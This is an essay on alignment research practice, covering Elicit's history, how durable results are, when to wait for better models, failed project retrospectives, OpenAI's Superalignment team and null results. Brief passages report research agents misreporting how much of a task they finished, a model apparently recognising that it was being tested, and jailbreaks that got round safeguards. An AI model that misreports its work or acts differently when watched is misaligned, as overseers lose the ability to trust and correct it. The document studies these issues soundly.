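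By October 2020 Ought had turned to a different project and built Elicit, a tool to help people make forecasts that depend on judgement, such as whether a court will overturn a ruling. Ought explained in *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) that human work was too expensive to make good reasoning widely available, so it needed automation. It also saw forecasting as a place to try out safe ways of delegating thinking to machines.

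Elicit later became a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Ought's co-founder Stuhlmüller called this the natural continuation of the experiments with people, because language models could now do the steps. In the Latent Space interview *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Stuhlmüller said Ought could have run the same experiments with models if suitable ones had existed in 2017. Jungwon Byun, the other co-founder, said a product could affect people's lives more directly than publishing research and hoping someone else would use it.

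In September 2023, Elicit became a separate company with $9 million in funding. The board of Ought (2023) said Ought sold Elicit because Elicit could raise money and grow more easily on its own, and because Ought would hold a valuable stake in it. Most of the staff moved to the new company, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

Ought's change of direction should not count as evidence that people can't judge an argument one step at a time, because none of these reasons shows that the original method failed. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai found the results inconclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up. Ought later returned to the idea with machines in place of people, and its *Updates* include a software library and tutorial for breaking up problems with language models.

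Newer models have also taken over some of the work that Elicit was first built to support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecasts of users on the forecasting website Metaculus. A tool that helps people write down their own probabilities is less useful when a model can forecast nearly as well as the crowd.

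### Which results last

Exact measurements of a particular model tend to go out of date first. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described tests for *universal jailbreaks*, general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The institute's testers had needed only minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models, but needed several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. Anyone who had planned a defence around the earlier figure would have been relying on an obsolete estimate.

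The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. By repeating its tests on new models, the institute could measure what had changed and see which conclusions still held. The broader finding held, since testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection still varied between companies.

A new model can also make an old test misleading by recognising that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did with Anthropic's tests. Scores on the same test can then improve without the model being any safer.

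Results that don't depend on a model's current abilities should last longer. The proof that contrast-consistent search can settle on something other than truth applies to any model, and theorists were still working on the 2020 obstacle to debate six years later. Code that others can run on a new model is likely to outlast the scores it first produced. The lie-detector team's fine-tuned chemistry model may be obsolete within a year, but the procedure for making and checking such models could remain useful.

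Problems that arise from how developers train models may also persist. Ought argued early on for supervising the steps an AI system takes as well as its final answer. In a June 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller said the case for this still held. Elicit had asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers, and when it then asked how many they had analysed, general-purpose models replied that they hadn't done the whole task. Stuhlmüller blamed training that rewards convincing outputs without checking the work behind them. The test was informal and Stuhlmüller sells a competing product, but the result is an example of a weakness that greater ability has not automatically removed.

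A researcher can get some warning by testing a finding on several existing generations of models. An effect that weakens steadily from older to newer models will probably not last long. One that stays the same or grows is a better basis for a long project, although a change in training methods could still make the effect disappear.

### When to wait for better models

Sometimes the best response to fast progress is to postpone the work. Suppose a result loses half its value every 12 months, and a project would take 30 months with today's models. A model expected in 12 months might let the same team finish it in 10. If the team waits and the new model helps that much, it finishes after 22 months and keeps 28% of the result's value, compared with 18% if it starts now. If the team waits and the model doesn't help, it finishes after 42 months and keeps only 9%. Waiting also frees the first 12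 months for other work. Counting only the value of this result, waiting is better if the new model has more than about a 46% chance of helping that much.

Short projects have less to gain. Suppose that research speed doubles every g months and that a team must keep the tools it starts with. For a project of length L, one more month of waiting reduces the time needed by about L × ln(2)/g months. Waiting brings the finishing date forward only if this saving is more than one month, so the project has to be longer than

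g/ln(2) ≈ 1.44g

If research speed doubles every 12 months, a project that would take less than about 17 months should start now. A longer project should wait only until faster research would shorten it to about 17 months. A team that can switch to better tools partway through has less reason to wait. Rivals will get the same tools, so a team that waits may finish at the same time as several others.

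A team can do useful work while it waits for better models. Ought used people to develop its experiments before models could take part, and Stuhlmüller was already trying out GPT-2 when Byun thought it a waste of time. Byun later conceded to Latent Space that Stuhlmüller had been right. But timing is hard even for people who follow the technology closely. Elicit began rebuilding its product around AI agents in March or April 2025. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that this had felt late at the time but, in retrospect, was perhaps slightly early.

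Postponing a project is a mistake when others need the result for a decision they will make soon, or when the thing under study may disappear. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that the readability of models' reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. A researcher who waited for a better model before studying that reasoning might find that nobody can follow the new model's reasoning.

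## What other published retrospectives report and omit

AISafety.com's founder published an account of why the start-up closed, but many projects end without one. A *retrospective* is a published account by participants of how a project went and why it ended or changed. It can include information that experiments and publication records lack, such as what worried a founder or why a team stopped. But participants are judging their own work, and they already know the outcome.

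### Six accounts

Coordinal Research tried to build a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, and the system would write the code, run it and return a report. The founder worked on it for about 18 months from autumn 2024, with two co-founders in succession, and raised $125,000. In early 2026 the founder spent about $30,000 testing the system on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and nearly tripled its average score in a month. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it, and the founder, who was burned out by then, decided to stop unless someone funded the work. In April a grantmaker turned down a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience. The founder blames constant fundraising, doing three jobs at once and showing the work to others too late. Meanwhile, AI companies had built similar features into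 their own tools. The founder recommends sharper milestones and suspects that small grants can do harm, because they keep a project going without paying for enough work to test it.

Conjecture, an alignment company, started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. Eight months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Conjecture* that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They had spent too long polishing a few pieces of work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. Their incubator for independent researchers had taught its five participants about the field but had not produced the radically different research agendas the company wanted. They decided to work in shorter cycles and publish rougher results, and wished they had approached venture capital investors sooner.

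*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes the Moonshot Alignment Program, which asked participants to work on the hardest parts of alignment for up to five weeks. The program attracted 298 applicants but started two weeks late, and only about 15 people took part. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on the team could write it. Reading lists and guides also took much longer to prepare than expected. Next time, the organiser plans to allow at least three months for preparation and to promise feedback to only 50 people. Neither this account nor Conjecture's gives a budget.

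The Center for AI Policy, which urged the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. A former employee blames hasty hiring and disagreements about direction, but also thinks funders held advocacy to too high a standard. *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) describes an AI safety education project whose founder had run out of money, had come to think the project less important and was tired. The founder advised against relying on volunteers.

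### What the authors blame

The table adds AISafety.com to these five. A dash means that the author did not clearly name a cause of that type.

| Project | Wrong idea | Poor execution | Funding or management | Changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinal | – | Showed the work to others too late | Constant fundraising; two co-founder splits | AI companies built similar tools |
| Conjecture | – | Long projects; too much polish | Months spent making research appeal to funders | – |
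| Moonshot | – | Guides not ready | Late start; promised too much feedback | – |
| Center for AI Policy | – | – | Hasty hiring; unclear direction; lack of money | – |
| AISafety.com | GPT-3's mistakes did not reveal a lasting weakness | Unfamiliar technology | Too much work for one person; trouble finding customers | GPT-4; competition from Microsoft |
| RAISE | Less important than its founder had thought | Relied on volunteers | Ran out of money | – |

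All six authors blame funding or management, and only two clearly say that their central idea was flawed. Coordinal's founder, who now thinks AI companies would have built most tools like Coordinal's anyway, could count as a third.

This does not mean that failed alignment projects usually have sound ideas. Only Coordinal, Conjecture and AISafety.com did technical work, and a training course or an advocacy group has no scientific hypothesis to refute. Organisational trouble can also end a project before anyone finds out whether its idea works. Moonshot lost about 95% of its applicants before it began, so its failure is almost no evidence of what five weeks of concentrated work on hard problems could achieve. Redwood and MIRI ran longer technical programmes, and neither settled whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

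The advice in these accounts conflicts. Coordinal's founder wishes that the team had, six to ten months earlier, produced results that funders could understand, while Leahy and colleagues regret spending months producing such results. Both could be right about their own organisations. But the grantmaker that rejected Coordinal's budget cited a lack of research experience, which earlier benchmark scores might not have remedied. The founder can only guess whether starting the tests sooner would have helped.

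### Missing accounts and interested authors

Authors who write alone may never hear objections that could change their explanation. When the former employee of the Center for AI Policy started writing, they believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. People outside the organization who knew the funding world said that its own mistakes mattered more, and the employee revised the account.

Authors may also need money or staff for their next project. The post by Leahy and colleagues, for example, advertised more than nine jobs. This need could tempt authors to hide their failures, but admitting them can also help by making an organisation look honest, so even a harsh account may be biased. Nanda, for instance, praised the post's candour.

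The biggest gap in published retrospectives is the projects nobody writes about. Only a few entries in the *Postmortems & Retrospectives* list on the forum LessWrong describe a technical alignment project. Most cover subjects such as meetups, the COVID-19 pandemic and personal habits. An organisation that closes usually has to explain itself to donors and staff, but a researcher who drops an idea after six weeks may only have to tell a supervisor.

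This difference alone could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose 100 projects end, 20 for organisational reasons and 80 because the idea failed. If teams publish accounts of half the projects in the first group but only 5% of those in the second, there will be ten accounts of organisational failure and four of failed ideas. Organisational failure would then make up about 71% of the published accounts, although it caused only 20% of the endings.

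### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) reported that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

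No research finding ended the programme. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that the team never received close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. The team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for more computing power, and that he stopped directing the team after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most thought the shortage got worse after that, while one said it had existed from the start.

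The promise was hard to enforce because OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team only 1% in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. If OpenAI had set an amount for each year, the team could have spotted a shortfall early and decided whether to object, shrink its plans or leave.

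Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They emphasised testing models under development much more than theories about future ones. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, some because people who criticised OpenAI could lose their vested shares under its exit agreements. Altman said the company had never enforced that clause and was changing it.

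Readers therefore had to rely largely on anonymous critics and brief public statements, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. None of this is evidence about whether the team's research ideas would have worked, so the closure alone is not a reason to avoid pursuing them. OpenAI has since disbanded another team with a similar name, moving its seven employees elsewhere in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

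### Do researchers leave hard problems too early?

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

In one of his examples, Alice spends a few months on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting accurate reports of the information inside a model. She correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, produces some small but tangible results and keeps his funding. Neither has done anything foolish, but when this happens with many people, the field fills with researchers like Bob.

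The effect could be fast. Suppose 50 people work on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and that in each funding round 10% of the first group and 60% of the second have results to report. If funders renew only those people, 5 remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one after one round. After two rounds, the hard problem's expected share of researchers has fallen from half to about 3%, even if solving it would be far more valuable.

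Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. Carol glimpses the central difficulty, sees no way to begin and turns within seconds to something easier. She later justifies this, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful step. This is the mistake that experiments on escalation can't detect, because she leaves a hard problem before properly trying it. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because he thinks they can more often see where to start. He would also give them a community largely separate from the existing field.

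Many readers disagreed with *The Field of AI Alignment*. One commenter pointed out that theorists don't agree on which parts of alignment are hard, so some people who persist will be working on the wrong problem. The commenter guessed that this had done as much damage as the drift to easy work, and noted that many leading agendas of 2018 had made little progress. *Have we already lost* (2026) likewise finds that several ambitious agendas, including singular learning theory, have yet to pay off in a big way, though work on them continues.

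Another commenter compared alignment with the early history of language models, when critics dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching and many academics disliked GPT-2, even though these were real steps towards more capable AI. Wentworth replied that every field produces poor work, but that in alignment the poor work is what spreads. He conceded that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Much of the disagreement, at least about interpretability, is therefore over how soon advanced AI will arrive.

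Some details of the argument are weak. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs for much of the problem, but a commenter with figures from MATS said that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates. Debate is also a poor example of an easy subject, given the obfuscated-arguments problem, so Bob may have found an easy way into a hard problem.

The claim about funding is more convincing than the one about flinching, because it doesn't depend on knowing what researchers are thinking. It also has some anecdotal support. One junior researcher was happier after they stopped chasing papers, but would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress. In a related warning about Conjecture's move to shorter cycles, Alex Flint replied that people who had made real progress in alignment seemed to have spent long periods staring at the problem.

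### What to write down during the project

LessWrong's list recommends judging the reasoning behind a decision as well as the result, by asking whether better thinking with the information available at the time would have led to a better choice. An author's memory of that information is unreliable once the outcome is known. Coordinal's founder now thinks the benchmark tests should have come before the platform. A note from the previous year explaining the original order would help readers judge whether the mistake was foreseeable.

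Numerical estimates are especially useful because they are hard to reinterpret. Elverlin's *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* reports a 20% chance of success, estimated in November 2021, and a grant application that put the chance of failure at 60%. If every outcome was either a success or a failure, the application implied a 40% chance of success, twice the other estimate. Someone who remembered only that success had seemed unlikely would not notice the difference.

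A useful record needs only a few lines at each review, covering the options the team considered, its estimate of success, the evidence, the time and money spent so far, and the reason for the decision. The lie-detector team's entry might read: "On 19 February, the average score was 0.55 on four copies. The positive control passed, but a probe trained on labelled answers reached only 0.58. We think there is a 70% chance that no general linear signal exists. We are switching to one type of lie, and would return if a labelled probe passed 0.70 on a newer model. We have not tested other layers."

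The list of what a team didn't test is the part of a retrospective that matters most to anyone who later wants to try the idea again. It makes readers less likely to overreact by writing off every similar approach. According to one commenter on Wentworth's post, many people concluded that any approach like MIRI's was doomed when MIRI in effect declared defeat.

The record should also contain the project's original question and every later change to it. If each new question is easier than the last, and answering it would no longer help answer the original, the team may be drifting in the way Wentworth describes. Former colleagues can check the finished account for errors and add their own explanations. Coordinal's founder showed the text to both former co-founders before publishing it.

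## Publishing null results in machine learning

A *null result* is a failure to find the effect or improvement that an experiment was designed to test. A record of a failed project helps other researchers only if they can find it. In machine learning they often can't, because most papers that propose a method report that it beat the existing ones. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, think the field is more willing to publish the failures of established methods than those of new ones. A famous example of a published failure of an established method is a 1994 paper on why recurrent networks struggled to learn, which led to the LSTM design three years later.

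### How missing failures distort decisions

The most obvious harm of leaving null results unpublished is that teams repeat failed work. Suppose teams try the same bad idea one after another, each spends two months on it, and one published failure warns off the rest. If each team publishes with probability r, an average of 1/r teams will try the idea before the warning appears. That is two teams and four months of work if r is 50%, or 20 teams and 40 months if r is 5%.

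Missing failures also make every method look better than it is. The table assumes that researchers publish 90% of their successes, and gives the share of published attempts that are successes:

| Attempts that succeed | If 50% of failures appear | If 5% of failures appear |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a useless method that sometimes gets lucky) | 9% | 49% |
| 30% | 44% | 89% |
| 60% | 73% | 96% |

When researchers publish few of their failures, a reader can hardly tell a method that works 30% of the time from one that works 60% of the time. If they published fewer than about 4.7% of failures, even the useless method would have more published successes than failures. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models how a community's confidence in a claim changes with each published result. In that model, false claims often become accepted facts unless researchers publish enough negative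 results.

This affects decisions about stopping. Suppose the lie-detector team believes, based on published results, that its method has a 90% chance of being sound, when the full record would support only 40%. The team then makes a careful attempt that would have an 80% chance of success if the method were sound, and it fails. That failure lowers the 90% estimate to 64%, but it would lower the 40% estimate to 12%. The team would probably keep looking for a bug when it should stop.

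A reliable figure for the share of machine learning papers that report null results is hard to find. The available measurements concern inflated successes. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) cites a finding from a neighbouring applied field that 79% of papers claiming to beat standard methods used weak baselines. Karl and colleagues cite a review of models for diagnosing COVID-19 from medical data, which examined the 62 most promising of 2,212 studies and found none clinically useful. These figures suggest that the published record is too favourable, but they don't measure how many failures are missing from it.

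It is also unclear who is responsible for null results going unpublished. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) blames both authors who don't report failures and journals that don't select them, and considers the two effects hard to separate. BITSS's *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* summarises a study that found results mostly went unpublished because their authors thought them uninteresting. If machine learning is similar, a new outlet won't help unless it also persuades authors that their failures are worth writing up.

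### Workshops and journals

Two series of workshops, which are small meetings attached to large conferences, specialise in negative results. One of them, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, met in April 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and asked for negative results from developing, aligning and evaluating language models. Papers could be up to four pages, or two for a "tiny" paper. According to its *Reviewer guidelines*, reviewers could nominate papers for two awards, for the most surprising negative result and the best explanation. The next meeting, on 11 December at the NeurIPS conference, is about failures of AI in biology, so a team with a null result about lie detection may have to wait for a suitable theme.

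The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP takes papers of up to four pages on language processing. It invites reports of failed techniques that many practitioners would think reasonable to try, especially with an explanation or hypothesis, as well as trivial baselines that work suspiciously well and results that depend on random starting values. It scheduled its seventh meeting for October 2026 in Budapest, with a submission deadline nearly five months earlier. For that meeting, it planned to let authors nominate the work that had reported the original success, so that everyone could discuss the discrepancy.

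The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as an exercise in repeating published experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the challenge is now an official track of the conference, and describes a careful failure to reproduce a result as just as valuable as a confirmation. Accepted papers will be presented alongside the main programme in Sydney this month. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment, and its papers are not part of the conference's proceedings. They must also concern claims published since 2025, so a team cannot use the track to publish the failure of its own new idea.

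Authors must first get these papers into *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which reviews submissions year-round. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* are whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims. This suits null results well, because a team that can't show that probes never detect trained lies may still be able to show that its own probe missed them in one model. In October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which also emphasises technical correctness, began accepting papers year-round.

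Alignment research now has its own journal, *The Alignment Journal*, which announced on 22 October that it was open for submissions (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). It is seeking more negative results, including impossibility theorems, refutations, and attempts at formalisation that failed "for an articulable reason", but a paper's main claim must remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The proof that contrast-consistent search can settle on something other than truth would meet this requirement, but a low score from one lie detector would not. The journal rejects most purely empirical findings of that kind without review.

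*Preregistration* goes further by having researchers publish their question and method before they have results. Karl and colleagues report that it has not caught on in machine learning, despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to be flexible. They suggest a two-stage review instead, in which reviewers would first judge the idea and experimental design without seeing results, then check the completed paper.

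Neither system suits open-ended exploration, but the lie-detector team's stopping plan already contains most of what a preregistration needs, since it sets the scores, dates and thresholds before work begins. Posting the plan online would take minutes, and anyone who found it a few months later with no result attached could ask what happened.

### Forum posts and laboratory notes

Many failures in alignment research appear online without formal review. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that works mainly with open models, started its research notes to make it easier to share preliminary results without waiting for a paper. One EleutherAI note reports on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a large model trained on a smaller model's imperfect labels becomes more accurate than the smaller one. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They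 measure it by

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

where "student" is the large model's score, "weak" is the small model's, and "ceiling" is what the large model scores when trained on correct labels. A value of 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as if the labels had been perfect.

The EleutherAI team reproduced the basic effect on all 21 datasets where it could have appeared. They tried to strengthen it by retraining the large model on its own improved labels, changing the training objective, and using probes to filter or replace doubtful labels, but none of these changes helped consistently. The most promising change, which encouraged the large model to be confident, did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. This improvement was not significant at the 0.05 level in either of the two tests the team ran, which take the size of each difference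 into account and gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. A test that only counted wins would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.013. The team included the settings and code in their note, and cautioned that encouraging confidence may work better in larger models.

While still working on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a collection of findings that did not meet its standard for a paper. In one, the team tried to reproduce an Anthropic technique for reviving units that never become active, but the technique did worse than the existing method. A small change made it competitive, though not clearly better. The team expected some of the findings to be wrong and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's ideas at a lab meeting.

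Informal posts are quick to publish, but nobody has to check them. In the comments on *My failed AI safety research projects Q1 Q2 2025*, the independent researcher who wrote the post thanked a reader for going through the projects in such depth. The reader replied that they had only taken a quick look and had just noticed that one of the linked code repositories was private. In an earlier post about its plans, the Alignment Journal complains that few forum posts get deep scrutiny, that universities don't reward the experts who provide it, and that workshops don't provide formal publications for a researcher's career. The claim about workshops is too sweeping, since the Insights workshop publishes proceedings, but a short workshop paper probably counts for less than a journal article.

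Criticism outside the main venues can also be hard to find. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) mentions a critique in the online journal Distill that has received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Some of that gap is normal, because most responses to a famous paper are less famous. Even so, a researcher who finds the original paper may never learn about the response.

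Authors can avoid much of the trade-off between speed and review by posting a result first and submitting it later. The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint, and the Insights workshop allows one. Writing still takes time. If a null result would save another team six weeks, spending four weeks on a full paper saves time in expectation only if there is at least a 67% chance that such a team exists and will read it. A two-day note needs only about a 7% chance. This calculation ignores the effect on the author's career, which may be a good reason to write the full paper.

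### Are unexplained failures worth publishing?

Karl and colleagues argue that publishing more failures would spare others the same work and encourage riskier ideas, because researchers could still publish if an idea failed. They don't want null results to make up most of the literature, and they accept that the average paper reporting an improvement has more impact.

One objection to publishing null results is that a method may have failed only because of poor tuning or a bug. Karl and colleagues reply that a small improvement may also come from a lucky setting or handpicked datasets, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments either way. Their point about reviewing is fair, but it overlooks that a reproducible success proves at least one version of a method works, while a failure rules out only the versions the team tried. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026)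 accordingly notes that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does.

Another objection is that other researchers learn little from an unexplained failure, and a failure with a good explanation is already publishable. If both claims were always true, special outlets for failures would have little purpose.

An explanation doesn't guarantee publication, though. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which a new training algorithm seemed to beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that the older algorithm had been badly tuned in the comparison, but thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it and discussed the finding only on Twitter. The explanation was clear and useful to anyone choosing between the algorithms. But this is a single case, and a venue might have accepted a paper if the researcher had submitted one.

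Several unexplained failures can also add up to good evidence against a method. In the earlier example, one careless failure lowered the estimated chance that a method is sound only from 30% to 23%. If six teams each had such a failure, each might reasonably try again, but someone who could see all six would put the chance at about 5%. This works only if the teams' mistakes are independent, so readers need to know whether the teams used the same code. They also need to know about any attempts that succeeded.

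Venues disagree about whether a paper must explain its null result. In 2020, the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better preferred papers that explained why an approach had failed, but did not require an explanation if they showed why the result was interesting. An explanation can also come later. EleutherAI first reported that its new methods for detecting unusual behaviour inside a model did not consistently beat simpler ones. In a follow-up, detection was much worse on a second model, and the team traced this largely to how much a model's internal activity differed between normal and unusual contexts. This explains why detection worked better on one model than the other, but not why the new methods did not consistently beat the simpler ones.

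A small experiment with an AI research agent supports both sides. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), the agent solved none of three wave-simulation tasks without help, one with records of earlier successes, and all three with records of earlier failures. Records of success could mislead the agent because a set-up that worked on one problem sometimes failed on a related one. But in the case the paper examines, the failure record specified what to change and ruled out two alternatives, so it was closer to an explained failure than to a bare report of failure.

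The objection is therefore stronger against long papers than against short notes. A note that takes two days to write can be worthwhile if it slightly shifts a few readers' estimates. A paper that takes a month is worth writing only if its result would change what people do, which usually requires at least a partial explanation of the result.

Schaeffer and colleagues are more concerned with published claims that turn out to be wrong. They want conferences to create a peer-reviewed track for refutations and critiques, with the criticised researchers taking part in the review. Their examples include an award-winning paper on training models privately, whose method other researchers found to be no more private than a naive baseline. They chose "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still lead to misleading conclusions. They acknowledge that some of their evidence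 is anecdotal. The proposal appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, and no major conference seems to have adopted it, although the new reproducibility track partly overlaps with it.

For a researcher deciding whether to continue, refutations are most useful at the start of a project, since most projects build on a published method. They reveal much less about how many other teams have tried the researcher's own idea and given up without publishing. Finding that out requires the kind of publication that Karl and colleagues want.

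### What makes a null result worth reading

A published failure may lead readers to abandon a good idea if they think the attempt was more careful than it was. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* shows how easily this could happen. It tested a deepfake detector that analyses the frequencies in an image as well as the image itself. The design first appeared to do worse than its competitor, but a different training procedure removed the deficit. When both designs used the same procedure, the frequency analysis made no detectable difference. A report written before the training procedure was changed could have wrongly concluded that the design hurt performance.

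Readers can judge a null result if the write-up covers five things. The example assumes the lie-detector team writes up its result after the week-six review. As before, the numbers are invented.

| What to report | The lie-detector team's answer |
|---|---|
| Tuning effort | 30 combinations of training prompts and penalties, chosen on separate data; only one layer tested |
| A positive control | The probe found a marker word added to every lie, and scored 0.84 on prompted lies |
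| Number of runs | Four fine-tuned copies, with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.04 |
| A fair baseline | A judge model, also given 30 different prompts, scored 0.71 on the same transcripts |
| The cause, or causes ruled out | A probe trained on labelled answers from the copies reached only 0.58, so poor training examples are not the whole explanation; a signal in another layer, or one that a linear probe can't read, remains possible |

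The number of runs matters because "no significant difference from chance" could describe either a useless probe or an experiment too small to detect a good one. With four copies, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.49 to 0.61. The team can't be sure the probe does better than guessing, but it can rule out the 0.80 target and the 0.70 threshold.

The conclusion should be no broader than the experiment. The team can defend the claim that "linear probes on this layer did not reliably detect trained lies about chemistry in this model." The broader claim that "probes can't detect learned lies" would discourage people from testing other layers, models and kinds of lie. If the team shares its code and the fine-tuned copies of the model, someone else could run those tests in days. Karl and colleagues consider usable code even more important for null results than for successes.

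They also recommend asking whether a null result is surprising, because an obvious one is hardly worth publishing. By that standard, the 0.55 result adds little, since Cooney and colleagues had already found that several detectors fail on models trained to hide something. The 0.58 result is more interesting because it suggests that even a probe trained on the right answers has little signal to find on this layer. The team should therefore put that result in the title and the first paragraph.
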